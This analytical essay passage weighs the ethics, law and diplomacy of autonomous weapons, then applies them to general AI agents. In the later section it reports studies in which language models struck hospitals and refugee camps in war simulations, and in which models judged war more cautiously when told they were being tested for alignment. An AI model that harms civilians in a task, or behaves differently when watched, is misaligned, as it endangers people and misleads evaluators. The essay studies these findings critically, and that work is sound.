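The moral case for accuracy also depends on which soldiers the machine is compared with. Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. Heller also uses human soldiers as the standard and writes that most critics accept it, but the critics he quotes set a higher one. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, for example, refer to a "competent and conscientious human soldier". Heller's evidence about frightened and sleepless troops suggests that a good enough machine could outperform an average soldier in that state, but it does not show that the machine would outperform a conscientious one.

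Another possible standard is the best available alternative, which Wood uses to compare the drone with the bomb. The following invented numbers show how the standards can conflict.

| Means of attack | Civilians killed by mistake per 1,000 encountered |
|---|---|
| Average soldiers | 4 |
| Autonomous weapon | 2 |
| Conscientious soldiers | 1 |
| Conscientious soldiers who can use the weapon's sensors | 0.5 |

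The weapon does better than average soldiers but worse than conscientious ones. It is the best available alternative if the commander can otherwise send only average soldiers. But if conscientious soldiers are nearby and can use its sensors, choosing the weapon would quadruple mistaken deaths.

Judging a weapon against the best available alternative is most sensible for a commander who has to act today, because it compares real options, but it works poorly for an army planning ten years ahead, because the army decides which options its commanders will have. If the army stops teaching soldiers restraint and spends the money on machines, the machines will eventually be the best alternative, even if they have not improved. Judging machines against a conscientious soldier avoids this problem, because that standard stays the same when real soldiers get worse.

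### Whether numbers are enough

Sparrow thinks "better than humans" may be the wrong test. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three, because he could have killed none. Sparrow argues that we can therefore reasonably expect perfect compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it. Sending a machine that we can't expect to comply would be defensible only if the number of dead civilians were all that mattered. That position is a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, which is controversial in the ethics of war. Sparrow concludes that "merely statistical" discrimination may fall short of what attackers owe to non-combatants.

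His example is persuasive because the soldier is at fault. An honest mistake by a careful soldier is different, and nobody can reasonably expect soldiers never to make one. A general who sends a thousand soldiers into a town knows that some of them will probably shoot a civilian by mistake. If sending them is permissible, knowing that a machine will sometimes err cannot be enough to rule out using it.

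Non-consequentialists can also care about accuracy. If an attacker owes each civilian due care, that plausibly includes choosing the weapon less likely to kill her by mistake. Sparrow's objection is stronger when the errors fall on a known group. A commander who knows that the software mistakes shepherds' crooks for rifles, but uses it anyway because its average accuracy is good, is endangering shepherds to make everyone else safer.

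Some writers appeal to the wishes of the civilians themselves. Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that this kind of consent is coerced, because the attacker threatens the civilians with something worse if they refuse. He is right that such a preference can't make the attack legitimate. But if the attack will happen anyway, the preference of the people in danger is surely a reason to choose one weapon over another.

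### Dignity and respect

Greater accuracy would not satisfy people who object to a machine killing even the right person. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a passage that Heller quotes that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. Heyns thought that letting a machine decide may amount to treating its victim as an object, and that it also removes the victim's last hope of mercy. This objection applies to the killing of enemy soldiers as much as to the killing of civilians.

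Sparrow tries to ground this in the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that we must treat people as persons in whatever we intentionally do to them, even in war. Applying the principle of distinction is part of treating people this way, because considering whether someone has a right not to be attacked acknowledges their humanity. If a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have considered whether that particular person should die.

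But Sparrow points out a weakness. We can also think of the robot as a tool, and then the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who will die either.

Sparrow therefore considers what using such weapons expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but is wrong because it shows contempt for the person's humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots that kill. He thinks this hostility reflects a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics might like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

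The survey may not support this interpretation, because people may dislike killer robots because they expect them to malfunction. That worry would fade if the robots proved accurate. The comparison with corpses is also incomplete, because respecting a dead enemy rarely leads to anyone's death. If soldiers would kill more civilians than robots would, refusing to use robots out of respect for the enemy would lead to more civilian deaths.

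### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons, even when it does what a good soldier would do. This might matter because motives seem to matter in human soldiers. Most people would be troubled by an army that knowingly sent a soldier who kills because he enjoys it, even if he killed only lawful targets and so violated no rule of distinction. A machine wouldn't kill for enjoyment, but it wouldn't have a good motive either. Still, in a passage that Heller quotes, Purves and his co-authors accept that reducing civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh this objection.

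Heller's main reply to these arguments is that autonomous weapons only carry out rules that people have chosen, so the people who program and activate them make the decision to kill. Those people can have good reasons and feel the gravity of what they are doing.

He adds that the objections would also apply to weapons that militaries have used for decades with little ethical protest. A bomber crew does not see its victims as individuals. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can hunt any submarine within range. Soldiers laying down barrage fire aim at an area rather than at particular people. Heller also doubts that victims would always prefer a human killer. They often couldn't tell the difference, and a machine would not kill out of racial hatred or ignore their pleading. It might also shoot more accurately and so kill them faster.

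The comparison with older weapons shows an inconsistency, but people could resolve it by condemning the older weapons too. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about landmines and anonymous killing at long range. The comparison also relies on a convenient example, the torpedo. An officer who decides to attack submarines in a stretch of open sea has already settled nearly everything about who will die, whereas one who tells a drone to attack armed men in a town leaves most of that to the drone, which must determine which men are armed and taking part in the fighting. Sari's legal analysis shows the same difference, since the drone must still single out its individual targets after launch.

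Heller's and Wood's arguments both depend on treating the weapon as a tool. If it is one, the reasons that count are the commander's, and the argument from right reasons fails. But Sparrow observes that this becomes harder to believe the more advocates praise a weapon's capacity for complex decisions. Such a weapon would judge, for example, whether a frightened man is surrendering, which a shell in flight does not do.

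Heller admits that no argument can refute someone who thinks death by machine is worse than death by mistake. He agrees with the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh that most people would choose a morally good robot over a bad human who kills the undeserving. A harder choice is between conscientious soldiers who would kill ten civilians by mistake and a machine that would kill nine. Concern for dignity could reasonably decide that case. But if the soldiers would kill 10,000 and the machine 1,000, dignity would not be reason enough to choose the soldiers, because nobody could justify the extra 9,000 deaths to the victims' families by explaining that a person had pulled the trigger. Dignity is therefore probably a reason to require that machines make clearly fewer mistakes than soldiers, rather than a reason to reject them however few they make.

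### A duty to use the more accurate weapon

Heller argues that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the duty in article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians would require armies to use them. Even Heyns accepted that such an obligation could exist if robots complied with the law better than humans. Wood thinks the law would require using the drone at the command centre unless the commander has an overriding military reason not to, such as needing to keep it for another mission.

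The duty can also require a commander to send a crew. Sari cites the lawyer William Boothby, who argues that the commander should do so if a crewed mission can verify the target and an autonomous one can't. In both cases the commander has to choose among the means feasible at the time. It is much less clear that the duty obliges a state to buy better weapons for the future.

A duty that applies attack by attack may also fail to reduce the total number of deaths. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. If machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die, and democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. He adds that lower civilian casualties would weaken their reluctance further. More civilians could then die overall because there were more wars, even if every commander chose the most accurate weapon. Heller points out that most weapons developed over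 the past century have had the same effect, so this is an objection to modern warfare as a whole. That is true, but fewer mistakes per attack still do not guarantee fewer deaths.

### Certification by tested performance

Critics usually want people to supervise autonomous weapons during the fighting, a requirement known as meaningful human control. Under ICRAC's version, a person must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Heller thinks people can't do this well. They trust machines too much, or too little after being warned about errors, and they lose concentration when they only have to watch. No one could follow every target a fast-moving swarm selects.

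He instead proposes "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from M. L. Cummings. Before an attack, while there is still time to think, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets, then confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers.

Certification would turn a vague claim of superiority into one that testers could check. But if Wood is right that the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, a general certificate would be worthless. Each certificate would have to state the terrain, the kind of target and how many civilians are likely to be present. Testing would be expensive, because each certificate would require hundreds of people. The standard "as well as human soldiers" also leaves unclear whether testers should recruit average soldiers or conscientious ones for the comparison.

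Sari's analysis also suggests that a certificate showing a weapon is generally good at confirming targets can't confirm that the particular person it is about to shoot is a lawful target. A commander who learns after launch that refugees have entered the area still has a duty to call off the attack, and needs a way to do so even if the weapon is certified. The army would also have to test the weapon again whenever the enemy changed its uniforms or learned to exploit the weapon's mistakes.

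## What campaigners and governments argue

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons first argued that machines could not tell civilians from combatants. They now put more weight on human control and dignity. Some governments that oppose a ban argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians.

### The original case for a ban

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They argued that such weapons could not "distinguish adequately between soldiers and civilians" or judge whether the civilian harm from an attack outweighed its military advantage. They also argued that the weapons would lack compassion, would leave nobody clearly accountable for unlawful deaths, and might make governments more willing to go to war.

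Human Rights Watch said the weapons "inherently" lacked the human qualities that restrain killing, although no such weapons existed yet. It reported that many experts expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years, but if the account of the drone test near Chasiv Yar is true, it took less than twelve.

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. It followed the example of campaigns against anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The ban on blinding lasers was the most encouraging precedent, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had fielded the weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons began in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon.

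That year Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, restated the argument about distinction more cautiously in the journal Ethik und Militär. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the weapons could comply with the law, but accepted that nobody had proved that technology could not solve the problem. Since nobody had proved that it could either, he appealed to the precautionary principle, under which anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful must show that it is safe.

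This position is easier to defend than saying the task is impossible, and it is close to Arkin's. But Arkin's moratorium would end once machines had shown they could distinguish civilians from combatants adequately, whereas a treaty ban would continue until states agreed to change it. Goose would also have banned research that could serve only fully autonomous weapons. Engineers could still have studied how a decision-support system could recognise a surrender, so the ban would not have stopped all the research needed to test his prediction.

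### From inability to human control

The emphasis began to change early. In the same article, Goose called the moral objection to letting machines decide who dies "perhaps the most powerful". He also demanded "meaningful human control" over the decision to kill in every individual attack on people, but left governments to define the phrase. Others had praised the weapons for lacking anger, exhaustion and the instinct for self-defence. Goose replied that losing human control would outweigh any such advantages, and that armies could get the same benefits from systems that people still controlled.

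The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, calls on its website for new law "to ensure human control over force". In the menu on its page *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, it still lists legal and humanitarian risks among the main issues, along with racial bias and "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data. The campaign has therefore kept its argument about distinction but no longer leads with it.

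Its demands show the change more clearly. According to Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban*, the campaign wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and weapons that would target people "even when used with human control". The second prohibition would cover even a weapon that had passed every test of telling civilians from combatants and had an attentive operator. Fear of mistakes could partly explain this prohibition, since tests and operators can fail, but the objection to treating people as data explains it better.

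The change matters because, if fair tests showed that a weapon shot fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers did, the result would affect some of the campaign's arguments more than others.

| Argument for a ban | Effect of the test results |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell civilians from combatants | Much weaker for the places and targets tested |
| Nobody can answer for a machine's unlawful killings | Still applies, though perhaps to fewer deaths |
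| People must control the use of force | Weaker if control is only a way to prevent mistakes, unchanged if it matters in itself |
| Selecting people as data degrades them | Unchanged |
| The weapons would spread to abusive governments and make war easier | Unchanged, or stronger because more governments would want them |

A campaign that relied only on the first argument would have to keep up with every advance in computer vision and might eventually lose. But campaigners who rely on the moral arguments must be willing to defend a ban even if it means more civilians die by mistake. Trabucco and Heller describe this as preferring "more death to less death" because humans do the killing.

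Campaigners were making moral objections before the technical one began to fail. The 2012 report was called *Losing Humanity*, and Goose was stressing the moral case when machines were still bad at recognising people.

The argument about distinction has also returned as a concern about algorithmic bias. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants at a January 2026 meeting wanted the draft rules to link such bias to the principle of distinction. A low average error rate does not answer this concern, as the example of the shepherds and their crooks showed.

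### The Red Cross position

The ICRC still bases its case largely on distinction. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Armies could use the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long and over what area each weapon operated, and require a person to supervise it.

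The ICRC starts from the view that commanders must assess every possible strike before they activate a weapon. This is feasible for a tank, which remains a military objective whether it is moving or parked, but much harder for a bus. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus would match the same target profile whether or not it was carrying soldiers.

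People's status changes faster still, and the signs of that change depend on context. The ICRC therefore considers it "difficult if not impossible" for an army to use autonomous weapons against people while directing its attacks only at lawful targets. It adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors, which might break the rule against denying quarter.

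There are two arguments here, and better machines would affect them differently. The first is that a generalised target profile cannot capture the many ways a person may show that they are protected. The ICRC states that only humans can reliably assess that context, but it gives no error rates for people or machines, and tests could prove the claim wrong. The second is that the commander does not know who will trigger the weapon, which remains true however well the weapon recognises people.

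The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but permit attacks on tanks and warships under strict limits, even though commanders don't know exactly which target the weapon will strike in either case. People differ because their legal protection can change after launch. A weapon that reliably detected the change and held its fire would remove much of the reason for treating them differently. The proposed ban therefore depends more on weapons' limited ability to recognise such changes than the ICRC's general language about human judgement suggests.

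It also has reasons that do not depend on whether the weapons can recognize civilians. The working paper warns that police forces might adopt the weapons, even though human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too. The ICRC points to anti-personnel mines, which states first tried to regulate through restrictions and precautions before many of them agreed on a complete ban. Goose had similarly predicted that an army allowed to use autonomous weapons in one place would be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle.

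That is a serious objection to relying on Wood's argument that a weapon can be lawful in a desert and unlawful beside a building site. Wood's other example shows a drawback of a complete ban. The ICRC's rule would forbid the small drone at the command centre, because it selects people as targets, but would not by itself forbid the bomb that kills everyone inside.

### The case against new prohibitions

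In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the United States listed ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Munitions could disarm themselves if they missed. Software could show commanders where civilians were and help them estimate the effects of an attack. Automated targeting could make strikes more accurate. Robots could also reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence, which is also Arkin's premise about self-preservation. Only some of these benefits need an autonomous weapon. For example, a map that shows a commander where a crowded school is would be a decision-support system, and few campaigners would object to it.

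The US Department of Defense issued its policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Goose described it as requiring a person "in the loop" for up to ten years, unless senior officials waived the rule. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser and does not require a person to approve each target. The department kept that wording when it revised the directive in 2023.

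The directive also addresses technical risks, requiring weapons to work as intended "against adaptive adversaries". The causes of failure Goose quotes from it include coding errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Critics raise many of these problems too, and the campaign sees them as reasons not to build the weapons, but the Pentagon treats them as matters for testing and design.

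Russia opposes new restrictions more bluntly. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law already applied fully to weapons using artificial intelligence, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for further preventive limits. The delegate also claimed that the weapons' big advantages could significantly reduce humanitarian harm, but offered no test results. Russia accepts that people should control the weapons, but thinks each state should decide how.

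Russia's argument that existing law covers autonomous weapons has some merit, since that law already prohibited the July drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if the station was a civilian object. But the attack also suggests that existing rules offer little protection when an army ignores them, and a new treaty might not solve that compliance problem either.

India told the meeting that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies and take account of one another's security needs. Goose saw this stigma as one of the main benefits of a ban, because stigma can influence even governments that refuse to sign.

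Trabucco and Heller oppose a ban for reasons more closely related to accuracy. They argue that its supporters assume machines will never comply with the law and that soldiers reliably do. In one of their examples, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in a place where enemy forces have attacked before. An attacker must recognise that the women are wearing civilian clothes, that they are cutting grass rather than digging trenches, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles. Researchers could compare how well soldiers and machines do each of these tasks, and how much both are likely to improve, before anyone decided that one group would always do better.

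This is a sensible way to study the problem, but their two objections to a ban are in tension. They call a ban impractical because the countries investing most in the weapons would not join, and unethical because it might make war more violent than necessary. But if those countries stayed out, a ban could hardly deprive them of a weapon that saved civilian lives, so the ethical objection is strongest if the ban succeeds.

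### The negotiating text

Since 2024, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on elements of a possible instrument under the Convention. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), repeats the existing rule. It prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and requires users to follow the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The draft doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require a weapon to match a human soldier.

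Instead, it relies largely on people to limit what the weapon can do. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
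- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

People would take most of these measures before the weapon finds anyone to attack, as navies do when they choose where to switch on a Phalanx. None of them requires a person to look at each target, so the draft's idea of control is much weaker than the one Goose proposed in 2014. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), about the draft's section on accountability, Stop Killer Robots welcomed measures to help users understand how a weapon works and called such understanding a key part of meaningful human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control.

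The last measure on the list might have made a large difference, though it was only something states "should" do. Read literally, "military objects" does not include people, so states that followed the measure would not have used autonomous weapons against soldiers.

In its working paper, the ICRC objects that the chair's July 2026 draft no longer restricted the weapons to objectives that are military by nature and did not prohibit weapons that target people. The draft did require the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. Those provisions come closest to a standard for telling civilians from combatants, although testers would still have to decide how reliable the functions must be.

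The experts debated the draft from 31 August. In Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty praised the draft's emphasis on the role of people in using force. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then circulated a revision the day before the deadline. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he had deleted a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. In the December version, that paragraph said states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring weapons that could not comply with the law. Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing obligations.

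The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on the report in EJIL: Talk!, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Later that month, the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a major advance. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Italy noted that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow a commander to do so by setting limits before launch. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

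### The November 2026 conference

The Convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, it announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument. The legal news service Jurist reported more cautiously that the 98 either supported one or were open to negotiating it. Because the August and November totals count different things, they do not show that 28 states changed their positions in three months.

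The Convention works by consensus, so a majority could not impose a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the other delegations continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

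A government can oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons without being confident in the machines. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States considered existing law sufficient, while other states wanted new rules because the law places obligations on states and people, not machines. Governments on both sides could still agree about how well a machine recognises a surrender.

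Early on 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Countries that wanted a treaty, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, had softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to a ban on weapons that target people.

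Supporters of a ban could try to negotiate a treaty in another forum, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but the countries furthest ahead in building the weapons probably would not join it. Russia, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against moving the talks. A treaty without the main military powers would depend on the stigma Goose was counting on, which may be harder to create if those powers can show that their weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

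## What the dispute implies for general AI agents

General AI agents are programs, usually built on large language models, that read documents, operate other software and carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer who tells an agent never to harm a certain class of people faces much the same problem as an army that must tell civilians from combatants. The closest evidence comes from researchers who have given language models military decisions to make.

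### Choosing targets from a list

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war between invented countries, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played the governments of six countries for 14 days. Each government could take up to three actions a day from a list of 30, such as opening peace talks or imposing sanctions. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets that soldiers and civilians both use, such as bridges and ports, and five on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals.

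| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Share of days with one, days 1–4 | Share of days with one, days 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.5 | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 1% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.9 | 0% | 13% |

Mistaken identity does not explain these cases. The list described a strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so a model that chose it had the information it needed to rule it out. Drinkall had told the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but did not tell them to obey the law of war.

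Six governments each taking three actions a day for 14 days make 252 choices. If Llama 3.1 made all of them, it picked a civilian target about once in 70 choices. Even at that rate, two out of three simulations included at least one such strike.

The models also chose deadlier strikes as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or shared target a death toll, averaged from three of the deadliest recent attacks on that kind of place. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are rough because the study is inconsistent. One of its lists of civilian targets has a commercial airport where the others have a school, and the toll for a refugee camp is 86 in one part of the study and 64 in another.

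All three models are now old, and Drinkall acknowledges that a list made up half of strikes may have encouraged bombing. The study also has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether officers working from the same list would have bombed more or fewer hospitals.

### Drafting a plan of attack

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a more realistic task. They turned 136 engagements from conflicts since 1945 into anonymous written scenarios and asked nine models to draft a commander's plan for each. Experts in military law wrote checklists of what the law required, and three language models used the checklists to mark the plans.

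| Model | Legal constraints obeyed | Legal constraints named | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79% | 75% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 70% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39% | 30% | 1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35% | 29% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 25% | 2% |

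Even the best model broke about one constraint in twelve. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations. Attacks on protected sites and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, which are closer to failures of distinction, together made up 46 per cent.

Small differences near the top of the table mean little. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average, and all three judges were also among the nine models tested. But the gap between large and small models is far too wide for these problems with the judging to explain.

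That gap matters for weapons because the three small models are the kind that might run on a drone. On a gaming laptop they took about half a minute to reach a decision, while the researchers considered five seconds a realistic limit for combat. Compressing the models made them faster, but they complied with the law much less often. The smallest Llama model's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, and it still needed 17 seconds.

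Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to recognise that a legal constraint applied, rather than because it ignored one it had recognised. Their evidence is that models which named more constraints also obeyed more. This is suggestive but weak, since large models do better than small ones at almost everything. Drinkall's models bombed places that the list had plainly labelled as civilian, so a better test would count how often each model broke a constraint it had just named.

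How often a model refused military questions also predicted little about its legal judgement. The three most capable models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, even though the researchers considered those just as violent.

### Telling a model that it is under test

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader who could start a war to force another government to change its policy. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high forecasts for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Every model rated each scenario ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested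 for alignment with human values" added at the start.

That sentence lowered willingness in all 20 models, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Without the sentence, the forecast chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models, but when it was included, forecast civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12.

However, civilian casualties did not clearly have more effect on the models' scores. On a scale that adjusts for the lower scores, the effect of high civilian casualties rose from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be random variation, while the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79. For the most part, reasons for going to war had less effect on the models' scores.

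Chupilkin does not claim that any model was deceiving anyone, and the experiment concerned starting wars, not choosing targets. Still, a model may do better in an announced safety test than it would in use. Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues measured whether their models recognised the scenarios as tests, so their figures may be too favourable.

### What written scenarios leave out

None of these tests shows whether a model could recognise a civilian in the field. In one WARBENCH scenario, the model reads that a building is a maternity hospital, that it shelters more than 800 people and that dust hides its Red Cross emblems, but a drone above the real building would record only a dusty roof.

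Somebody had already gathered that information and judged it reliable, which is the first half of the duty of verification as Sari divides it. The written scenarios mainly test the later steps, in which the commander applies the law to known facts. A weapon must do both, and if the two kinds of failure are independent, its overall chance of success is the two chances multiplied together. A system that recognises 90 per cent of hospitals and obeys the law in 92 per cent of the cases it recognises would correctly spare about 83 per cent of hospitals.

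Many general agents, though, work from documents, so a written scenario is close to their real task. The results may therefore apply better to an office agent than to a drone.

### A rule protects only the people an agent recognises

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to disconnect households that have not paid. The company tells it never to disconnect anyone who depends on medical equipment at home. Of 1,000 overdue households, 20 include someone who does, but the records show this for only 16. An agent that applies the rule perfectly to the records will still cut off the other four.

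What happens to those four depends on what the agent does when it does not know. Let *r* be the share of protected people whom it recognises, *c* the share of those whom it then spares, and *d* the share of unrecognised protected people whom it spares anyway because its default is cautious. Then

share of protected people spared = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

If the agent recognises 80 per cent of them and obeys the rule 95 per cent of the time, it spares 76 per cent. Perfect obedience would raise that only to 80 per cent. Suppose the developers instead leave its obedience at 95 per cent and add a default that it may not disconnect a household until the record confirms that nobody there uses medical equipment. If this catches three of the four unclear cases, *d* is 0.75 and the agent spares 91 per cent. In this example, adding the default spares many more households than perfect obedience would.

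The law of war's rule of doubt is such a default, and it has a similar drawback. Many households will keep their electricity without paying only because there is a blank in their records. A default also fails when the agent is confident but wrong, for example when a record from last year lists nobody as ill. The company can reduce that risk by having the agent check again just before it disconnects anyone.

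Developers cannot assume that a language model will be cautious on its own. When Li and colleagues removed parts of their scenarios, the models did not become more careful or ask for the missing facts. If details about civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, the models often based their plans on the troop numbers. Removing 60 per cent of the sentences cut the best model's score for tactical quality from 0.84 to 0.52, and contradictory reports hurt performance even more. However, the researchers had asked for a detailed plan, so a model that answered with a question would have failed.

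One part of their analysis shows how an evaluator could discourage caution. In the hospital scenario, some of the enemy fighters are children. DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered its troops to fire only at people actively using a weapon that threatened others, not at anyone simply carrying one. Wood recommends much the same for soldiers and machines operating among fighters in civilian dress. The researchers counted DeepSeek's order as a failure, calling it a "paralyzing rule of engagement" that would get troops killed. They may be right about the tactics, but a developer who trains agents on scores like these will teach them to act instead of waiting.

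The default is safer outside the model, in ordinary software that blocks a disconnection while the medical field is blank, as Arkin's ethical governor blocks an attack. Prompting the model to reason step by step can also help. When five of the models in WARBENCH did so before answering, their legal compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they were more likely to mention the constraints before settling on a plan.

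The company should also avoid judging the agent by overall accuracy. Because so few households are protected, an agent that disconnected all 1,000 would be right in 98 per cent of cases.

### Limiting where the agent can act

A navy that switches on a Phalanx far out at sea does not need the gun to recognise fishermen. Similarly, the electricity company could let its agent disconnect only warehouses and offices, and send only reminders to homes. The agent would then hardly need to recognise patients.

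Such limits are easier to check than an agent's judgement. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that an agent has no access to household meters, whereas measuring how reliably it recognises rare cases may take thousands of examples. But someone still has to set the limits correctly. If a caretaker who uses a ventilator lives above one of the warehouses, the mistake is the company's, and making the agent more obedient will not prevent it.

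The limit also removes much of the agent's usefulness. Companies buy general agents because these can handle varied work, just as armies want weapons that can operate among buildings as well as at sea. People tend to give a restricted agent more permissions as they come to trust it, and each new permission brings back some of the judgements that the original limit had avoided.

### Comparing the agent with real clerks

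The fair comparison for the company's agent is with the clerks who would otherwise do the work. A clerk with 300 cases to finish by five o'clock will miss some notes about ventilators, and an agent that misses fewer is an improvement even if it still misses some.

As with soldiers, though, the clerks' performance depends partly on how the company organizes their work. It could give them fewer cases, or have the agent flag possible patients and leave the decision to a clerk. A rushed clerk makes mistakes one at a time, while an agent could work through the whole list before the first complaint arrives. Every copy of the agent would also make the same kinds of mistakes.

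### Pressure to finish the task

Pressure to complete a task could distort an agent's decisions in the way that fear distorts a soldier's, even though the agent has no life to protect. The soldier's threshold for shooting, *K* / (*K* + *L*), also applies to the agent if *K* is the weight on harming a protected person and *L* is the weight on leaving the task unfinished. If *K* is nine times *L*, the agent acts once it is 90 per cent sure that no protected person will be harmed. If a developer rewards finished tasks so heavily that *L* triples, the agent acts once it is 75 per cent sure.

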